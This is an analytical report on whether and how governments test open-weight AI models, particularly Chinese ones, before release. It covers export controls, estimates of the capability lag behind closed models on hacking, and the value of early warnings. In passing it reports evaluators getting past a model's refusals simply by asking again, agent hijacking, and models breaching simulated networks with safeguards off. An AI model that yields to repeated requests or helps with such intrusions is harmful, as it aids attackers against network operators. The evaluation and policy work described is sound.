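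CAISI's official duties still include looking for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign models, according to NIST. But neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known to have published an assessment of any Chinese model released after GLM-5.3, such as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

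## Chinese developers and foreign evaluators: why no early access is known

There is no public record of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax or any other Chinese developer giving a foreign government institute a model before its release. There is also no public record of a foreign third-party evaluator, such as METR or Apollo Research, getting a Chinese model early to test it for dangerous capabilities. The American, British and Japanese institutes have published results only for Chinese models that people could already use or download.

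Chinese developers may still have given foreign evaluators early access without it becoming known. Institutes test some models without announcing it, as UK AISI did with open-weight models in 2025, and an arrangement with a less closely watched company such as MiniMax could easily have gone unnoticed. UK AISI and CAISI did not explain how they got access to Kimi K3 for the tests they published a week after its launch. An ordinary customer account would have been enough, but Moonshot may have helped.

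Tse and colleagues describe the closest thing to early access, a staged release in which vetted security partners tested a model before it reached Z.ai's API. No foreign institute is known to have been among them. Software companies may also see Chinese models early. Moonshot recommends three programs for running Kimi K3, according to TechInformed, and the makers of such programs often prepare for a new model before its release. They check that the model runs properly but don't test whether it is dangerous.

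Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is known to have asked a Chinese developer for an unreleased model. If they never did, the lack of access is only weak evidence that a developer would refuse.

### What Chinese regulators test

The Chinese government has its own checks before a launch, but they mostly concern what a model says. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A technical document from 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks for the assessment, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. It set three pass marks:

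- At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of the questions it ought to answer.

A model could meet all three and still be very good at writing exploits. The 2024 document contained a request that companies pay attention to longer-term dangers, including self-replication and help with malware or biological weapons, but no test for them.

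The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so publishing weights on Hugging Face does not in itself require an assessment. A company that builds a Chinese chatbot with the downloaded weights has to register its own service. Most large developers also run a chatbot in China, so officials will usually have assessed some version of the model. That version may have filters that the downloadable weights lack. No published Chinese rule is known to require a developer to test weights for dangerous capabilities before releasing them.

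### What Chinese developers and laboratories test

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments organised by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models before release and disclose more about their safety work. Like the Seoul commitments that Zhipu had signed in May, these are voluntary and do not give foreign institutes any right to test models.

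The Seoul signatories also promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, but Zhipu (Z.ai) did not. In 2026, however, some of its staff worked with Concordia AI to write a framework for open-weight models, and the company held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work. These steps fit the promise to assess risks before deployment, though as far as is known, the company has not said that the Seoul commitments prompted them. It published no results on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, which it released two months before GLM-5.3.

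DeepSeek published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights. It rated the model's safety as moderate when run without external filters, which is how most people who download the weights will run it.

Moonshot ran the most specific test by a Chinese developer before a weight release, in October 2026. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, but still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

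Nobody outside the company has verified these figures. An evaluator with the weights could train the model on hacking material and measure how quickly it regained the missing ability, which Moonshot's comparison does not show. Moonshot also said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, a release could be far more dangerous than any existing open model and still meet the standard.

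China also has organisations that could test models independently of the companies selling them. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework with Concordia AI that sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which a developer should stop. The laboratory tested various Chinese and foreign models already in public use and found that none crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks either, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

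These tests covered the kinds of danger that CAISI and UK AISI look for, most of which the state's content assessment doesn't cover. But the laboratory also develops its own models, and no Chinese developer is known to give it every major model before release. Fangcun AI, the Beijing group that tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October, had to use the public API.

### Rivalry and accusations

No Chinese developer is known to have publicly explained why it has not offered foreign testers early access. Several documented circumstances would discourage such an offer, but how much any of them influenced a particular company can only be inferred.

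The American evaluator belongs to a rival government. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argue even talks about AI safety would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Access to an unreleased model would give Washington more insight than talks would. American testers who found a flaw in a model that Chinese companies rely on might also keep the flaw for their own use. Chinese officials already feared that Washington would turn Anthropic's Mythos against China, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard.

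This worry is weaker for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If Moonshot plans to publish a model's weights in two weeks, American agencies will have them then anyway. Early access would give the agencies a short head start and whatever Moonshot told them about how it made the model.

That information could be a bigger problem for the developer. An evaluator who could read the model's raw reasoning or ask about its training data might find evidence that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable model, as the White House alleges. Questions about computing power could be awkward too, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which decides which American chips a Chinese developer may use. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November 2026 the department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries.

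American officials have their own reasons not to ask for early access. An agreement with Moonshot could look like an endorsement of a company that the White House accuses of copying. The day after Trump met Xi Jinping in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His concerns could equally be a reason to test the models sooner.

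### Chinese export controls

Chinese law may soon make some kinds of early access harder. In the summer of 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, both open and closed, including unreleased ones. The Standard reports that officials also considered making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. It is fairly safe to infer that, after meetings like these, a manager at Z.ai would probably want official permission before giving CAISI anything.

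On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, exporting the weights or other core technology of a large model would require a licence if the model crossed any of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- training that took at least 10^26 floating-point operations;
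- a size of at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have crossed the computing threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the limit. The size threshold would affect more developers, because Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models had already passed it. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes the restricted models more narrowly, as those trained on "important data", which could harm national security or public safety if it leaked.

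Neither Bloomberg nor ChinaTalk mentions foreign evaluators in its account of the draft. The table shows how the draft, as they describe it, would apply to four ways of giving foreign evaluators a model above the thresholds.

| Arrangement | Probable treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| The evaluator uses the unreleased model through the developer's API | No licence, since online use by overseas customers is outside the controls |
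| The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad for the evaluator | An export, but one that could qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer sends the evaluator unpublished weights | An export that needs a licence |
| The evaluator downloads the weights after release | No licence, since the technology is already public |

The ministry also promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports involving open-source AI. A developer might therefore find it easier to publish the weights than to send them to one foreign institute a month before release. But the draft cannot by itself explain why no early access is known, because it would not prevent early testing through an API and the lack of access predates it.

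The draft would also complicate cyber tests. It would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to discover vulnerabilities. To test a model's hacking ability properly, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse, and officials might well put that version in one of those categories.

The ministry has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, although the rules are not yet final. Registration covers licensing technology to someone abroad, among other things. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may mean open-source releases. The public had a month to comment on the draft, and the final version may differ.

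### Few obligations and little reward

Developers do not need a foreign government's licence to put model weights online. No American or British rule requires a Chinese developer to show a model to testers first, and the EU's power to demand access probably comes too late for testing before release.

The commercial reward also looks small. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese companies have won users and trust abroad by publishing their weights, without any government's approval. A CAISI evaluation could harm a company. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, the Commerce Secretary warned against relying on foreign AI.

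Early testing would still let a developer fix a flaw before customers or attackers found it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. For a company like Z.ai, which sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, fixing a weakness such as agent hijacking could help win cautious customers.

### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue on AI in Washington in September 2026. The White House said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said they expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue was also supposed to set up a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other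 to serious incidents.

The two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement included this. China promised more cooperation on AI in general terms in its account of the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. None of these accounts describes an exchange on testing models, so it is unclear whether officials held one by the end of the month.

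An exchange of best practices could produce testing methods that both countries accept, though it would not give anyone access to a model. A Chinese developer that used those methods could answer foreign doubts about its own results. The dialogue could also make it politically safer for Chinese companies to give American testers a model, which few would do without Beijing's approval.

The alert channel might be useful sooner. If the July findings on Kimi K3 had been alarming, American officials could have used such a channel to ask Chinese officials to delay the release of the weights. The two governments would first have to agree that a test result can count as a serious incident.

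The dialogue depends on a relationship that could quickly get worse. China has threatened countermeasures against the new chip controls, and the trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and an analyst quoted by CNA said this leaves Trump less room to deliver what he promises Xi. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. He could accept an exchange of methods but reject any arrangement that also binds American companies. China would be unlikely to open its unreleased models to inspection without getting the same access to American ones.

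### A neutral institute

A Chinese developer might be more willing to show a model to an institute in a third country. Singapore is an obvious candidate, since it has an AI safety institute and hosted the conference that produced the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. The developer would get a report that customers in Asia or Europe might trust more than one from Beijing or Washington, without having to give the model to the US government.

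Such an arrangement would need rules about who learns what. If the institute passed everything to the US government, the developer would have no reason to prefer it to CAISI. If it passed on nothing, American and European companies would get no time to prepare for a dangerous release. As a compromise, the institute could alert all governments only when a model crossed a threshold that everyone had agreed on beforehand, without sharing the full results.

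The United States or China could still stop it. UK AISI lost early access to new American models for a time in 2026 because the White House asked companies to withhold them, and a smaller country's institute would be at least as vulnerable. That institute would also need good tests for biological and cyber risks, and governments may not want to share secret test questions with testers who work with both sides.

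China has set up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which Xi has promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that people see it as a rival to American-led efforts. Chinese developers would probably find the organization easy to work with, but Western governments would have little reason to rely on its results unless their own experts took part.

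### Joint tests with Chinese institutes

Foreign evaluators could instead send their tests to China. Shanghai AI Laboratory could run them on an unreleased model and share an agreed set of scores. So could a member of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in 2025 as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The weights would stay in China, so the export controls on weights should not apply, and the developer would deal with an institute it already knows.

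The foreign side would have to trust that the Chinese institute had tested the right model and reported the results honestly. If the model was open-weight, the foreign side could check within weeks by downloading the weights and rerunning the tests, whereas with a closed model it might never find out. If the institute had reported false scores, the foreign side would not trust its next report. The check would not work if the developer changed the model between the test and the release, so it would also require a digital fingerprint of the weights, recorded when testing began.

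Governments could not use their most sensitive tests this way. Questions about weapons would be dangerous to share, and private questions would lose their value once a developer had seen them. Joint tests would therefore have to start with public material such as ExploitBench. Such tests can be too narrow, as the Kimi K3 assessment was, but they would be enough to detect a jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

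### Conditions on market access

Governments could also require independent testing for the models they buy, and cloud companies such as Amazon could require it before offering a new model. Developers that agreed to testing would gain paying customers, a more concrete reward than goodwill. Unlike a dialogue, this would not need an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

The condition would not stop anyone, including attackers, from downloading the weights and using them without a cloud company's approval. It would only work on developers that want income from hosting or official contracts. It would also fail if the test came too late. If a cloud company asks for a report when it lists the model, a week after the weights are released, the report helps the company's customers but gives nobody time to prepare. Chinese companies could suspect that the condition was a disguised ban, particularly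 if the American government ran the test and no Chinese model ever passed. Publishing the pass mark in advance and accepting several evaluators would reduce that suspicion.

A cloud company could make a simpler request, that the developer offer a hosted preview for at least 20 working days before releasing the weights and let evaluators test a version without filters. Moonshot and Z.ai have already waited roughly two weeks between launching a hosted model and releasing its weights, so the developer would have to wait only a few weeks longer. Evaluators would not need the weights, and the developer would probably not need a licence under the Chinese draft. But developers compete to publish first, and ChinaTalk points out that the draft gives them a reason to hurry, since the controls would not cover models whose weights are public before the final rules take effect.

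## How much does testing before release add?

A government that cannot get an open-weight model before release has two other ways to learn about it. It can test closed models, which have usually reached each level of capability first, and assume that open models will follow. It can also wait for the weights and test those. Early access is worthwhile only if the government learns something from it that it could not learn in either of these ways.

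### Closed models as an early warning

NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of its 2024 report on open weights, made the case for forecasting, arguing that closed models were good indicators of what open models would later be able to do. NTIA wanted the government to encourage independent or official testing of the strongest closed models, and to require it where the law allowed. It called the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open one matching it the "policymaking runway". Restrictions on open weights would work best during that time, because it may be impossible to withdraw a capability completely once one open model has it.

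As well as forecasting, NTIA asked the government to set criteria for testing some models before developers published their weights, and to publish the results as far as possible. The American framework of August 2026 follows only the first half of this advice. Its supporters could argue that tests of closed American models will show what open models will be able to do a few months later. But the executive order behind the framework classifies the benchmarking process, so a hospital or a software maintainer would get little warning unless officials chose to publish their findings.

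### UK AISI's estimate of the lag

UK AISI's July 2026 study gives the most detailed public estimate of how long open-weight models take to match closed models at hacking. The institute gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same tasks as a series of closed models. It then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and measured the lag as the time between their release dates.

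Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, eight would normally take a specialist with more than ten years' experience, and the rest fall in between. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2's lag of four months held at every level of difficulty, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier. UK AISI found the same closest matches when it repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one choice of budget.

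In "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 lagged by nearly seven months. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32, then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been a leader in hacking. UK AISI's range of four to seven months leaves out V4 Pro's result. That is reasonable for people preparing for the strongest open model, but V4 Pro was further behind than the range indicates.

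UK AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. Better agent software might help with the second problem. The institute also thinks its results slightly understate the open models' abilities, so the true lag may be a little shorter.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' list prices. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one run with Opus 4.5 cost as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A lag measured in months doesn't capture this difference in price. By the time a capability reaches an open model, many more people may be able to afford to use it and to retry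 when an attempt fails.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave another estimate of the lag in December 2025, for general capability, using outside data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published its own estimate in May 2026. Epoch AI's Barry later estimated the lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
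|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, December 2025 | General capability | 4 to 8 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability, V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 4 |
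| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The last two rows describe the same model and still differ by two or three months. Anyone who uses a lag to set a deadline should allow for at least that much error.

### Which model, and when

UK AISI said in July that it could not predict from its study whether open models would repeat the jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A lag of four to seven months would have put a repeat between August and November. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that the model could build complete exploits, as Mythos Preview could. That forecast would have been right, but a company that planned for the middle of the range would have been about a month late.

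The forecast would not have identified Z.ai as the source. In July Moonshot looked more likely, because its Kimi K3 had just beaten GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American tests. No single lag fit Kimi K3 well, either. It completed "The Last Ones" once in July, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, but it never produced a complete attack on ExploitBench. A government with only the forecast would have known roughly when to expect a worrying model, but would still have had to test each strong release to find it.

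It is also hard to predict how fast closed models will improve. UK AISI measures how long the hacking tasks are, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and UK AISI could not say whether they were an exception or the start of a new trend.

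The doubling time shows how much ability a lag represents. If it is 4.7 months, closed models can handle tasks longer than open ones can by a factor of:

2^(lag in months / 4.7)

That is about 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability, and defenders have to adapt to a bigger jump with each new open model.

Some of the warning time also passes before anyone receives the warning. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has strong security controls and no attack route planted by its designers. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according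 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. Defenders who learned of the danger on 1 December would have one to four months left. They may have longer, since the test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended.

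### Safeguards and other dangers

Tests of closed models can't show how readily a future open model will help an attacker. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI did see refusals, mostly of openly malicious requests. V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. These differences matter mainly for casual misuse in the first days after release, before someone uploads an altered copy.

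Flaws that harm ordinary users are equally hard to forecast. Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its weaknesses, and its developer cannot make them install a fix, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Somebody had to test DeepSeek's R1-0528 itself to learn how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on it, because no test of GPT-5 could have revealed this.

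UK AISI warns that its results cover no dangers other than hacking. The lag can vary a great deal by subject. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI report that put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

In tests that UK AISI described in December 2025, people without scientific training wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). No government is known to have published an estimate of how many months pass before open-weight models give the same help. A developer can also try to lengthen that delay by removing dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot said it did with hacking material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only a test of the model can show whether the removal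 worked.

The forecast would fail completely if an open-weight developer reached a dangerous capability first, because no closed model would have had the capability earlier. This has not happened in any of the tests described here, but NTIA allowed for the possibility when it recommended watching for open models that were about to surpass closed ones.

### Testing the published weights

Testing after release avoids these uncertainties, because the evaluator has the actual model. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published in July.

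The institutes wanted to see whether they could get the same results and did not try to measure dangerous capabilities. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, and general questions in 14 languages.

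The teams' results differed even on school mathematics, where Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain measured 94.8% and the United States measured 96.4%. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and found that their software extracted the final answer differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

Each team chose its own prompts for the reading test. The model scored 82.7 with the American team, which told it to reason step by step and gave it more detailed instructions. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's team and 73.3 with Britain's, both of which used basic instructions. The teams all tested the same model, so the nine-point difference between the American and British scores came from the testers' choices.

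Anyone with the weights can repeat such a comparison, but a single institute with a week's private access to a model could easily make a mistake like Singapore's without noticing. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later exercise that extended the method to AI agents and tested for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The nine participants included France and South Korea.

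Results from tests of published weights are therefore easier to check, but they come too late to affect the release. The Llama exercise began about three months after Meta published the weights.

### Four warnings about one release

Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on 1 June, and the model can break into a well-protected company network. The table shows what people could still do if they learned of the danger on each of four dates. The first is four months before release, when a closed model shows the same ability. The second is 30 days before release, the longest period in the American executive order. The third is four days before release, as with Kimi K3. The last is 22 days after release, as with GLM-5.2, when CAISI finished its testing.

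| Warning | Defenders | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February, from a closed model | Replace old systems; look for flaws with the closed model, if its developer gives them access | Change the training data, if training has not finished; plan a staged release | Pay for repairs and draft rules, without knowing which developer to approach |
| 2 May, from early access | Selected partners can test their systems with the model itself | Improve the safeguards, delay the weights or offer only a hosted service | Complete most evaluations, negotiate with the developer and alert allies |
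| 28 May, from the hosted version | Disconnect exposed systems and put staff on call | Postpone the weights | Warn the operators of important networks and ask for a delay |
| 23 June, from the published weights | Search for break-ins and use the model to find remaining flaws | Improve the next model | Publish advice and ask platforms to remove the files |

The February warning gives defenders the most time, and something like it has already worked. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. After a flaw is found, the software's maintainers still have to write a fix and its users have to install it, and some of them will take months.

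In May the developer still has many options, but probably can't retrain the model from scratch. Testers can learn things they couldn't have learned from a closed model, such as how the model behaves after fine-tuning. Defenders outside the selected partners learn nothing new unless the testers tell them.

In four days, a company could follow some of the advice that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated after the Zero Energy result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the steps. The company could cut off internet access to systems that don't need it and take offline old systems that it can't repair, but it would struggle to move all its staff to passkeys or rehearse a full recovery from backups in that time. The centre also wants companies to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. A company that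 could already do this would lose much less from a short warning.

By 23 June attackers have had the model for three weeks, and someone has probably uploaded a version that does not refuse requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing the files from the main platforms would still be a significant barrier to many casual attackers. CAISI also did not publish its GLM-5.2 results as soon as it finished them, so in practice the public would have waited longer.

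A simple model by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a rough idea of what these periods are worth. Commey argues that giving defenders a model first helps only if they have their protection in place before two other events, the public release and the moment when a well-resourced attacker gets a similar model some other way. If defenders need 1/μ days on average, attackers need 1/λ days on average, both times follow an exponential distribution, and the release comes after τ days, the chance that a defender is ready in time is:

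P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's starting assumption for attackers is about 1.05 years, or 384 days. The table applies the formula to fast, average and slow defenders.

| Average time defenders need | 120 days' warning | 30 days' warning | 4 days' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 97% | 93% | 33% |
| 60 days | 78% | 38% | 6% |
| 180 days | 43% | 15% | 2% |

A warning after the release scores zero by this definition, although it may still limit the damage. For fast defenders, 30 days of warning are nearly as good as four months, but for slow ones the longer warning is two or three times as useful, even though it comes from a different model. The figures for four days are probably too high, because under an exponential distribution some defenders finish almost at once, while most real repairs take a minimum amount of time. Commey chose the attackers' rate as an illustration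 and did not measure it.

### The argument over early access

Sceptics have two reasons to think early access is worth little. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the power to stop a release, and one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge this second point, though they favour testing before release. A careful developer that withholds its weights may therefore delay the release of such a model by only a few months.

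Withholding a model can also hurt defenders. Under Commey's baseline rates, a well-resourced attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute for the withheld model within a year, and an ordinary defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more to the defender's capabilities than to the attacker's. Commey does not conclude that developers should always publish. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, would gain almost its full capability from a release, and some of the harm they did might be permanent.

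The other reason is that people may already be able to download a model that is just as dangerous. This marginal-risk argument is strong for a model such as Muse Glimmer, but weaker when the new model costs far less to run than comparable models. UK AISI's figures show how large these cost differences can be.

Supporters of early access argue that only tests done before release can prevent harm, because attackers already have the model by the time any later test is run. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. Without early tests, they argue, people may learn that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

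Defenders who used Mythos Preview probably prevented some harm from hacking with GLM-5.3, even though they had no early access to GLM-5.3 itself. But only testing before release can change the release itself, and only if the developer is willing to act on the results. OpenAI acted on criticism of its gpt-oss experiments, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks on its own initiative. No outside test is publicly known to have stopped a developer from releasing weights.

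If the developer won't change its plans, the value of early access depends on how fast defenders can use the information. Against hacking, they can fix a good deal in 30 days, so testers can do some good even without the power to block the release. The sceptics are closer to the truth about biological weapons, because developing a vaccine or improving the screening of DNA orders takes much longer than 30 days, and a warning that couldn't delay the release of the weights would achieve little. But if a test led a developer to withhold a model that could help people make biological weapons, it could matter more than any test for hacking, because defenders have so few ways to make up for such a release.

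Early access also matters most for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, and closed models can help forecast when that will happen. An institute with few testers could concentrate on periods when, given the usual lag, open-weight models are expected to soon match a dangerous ability that a closed model has already shown. For the ability to break into a network like Zero Energy, that period begins in January 2027. An institute that waited until then to ask developers for access would have to negotiate terms while the models were being released.
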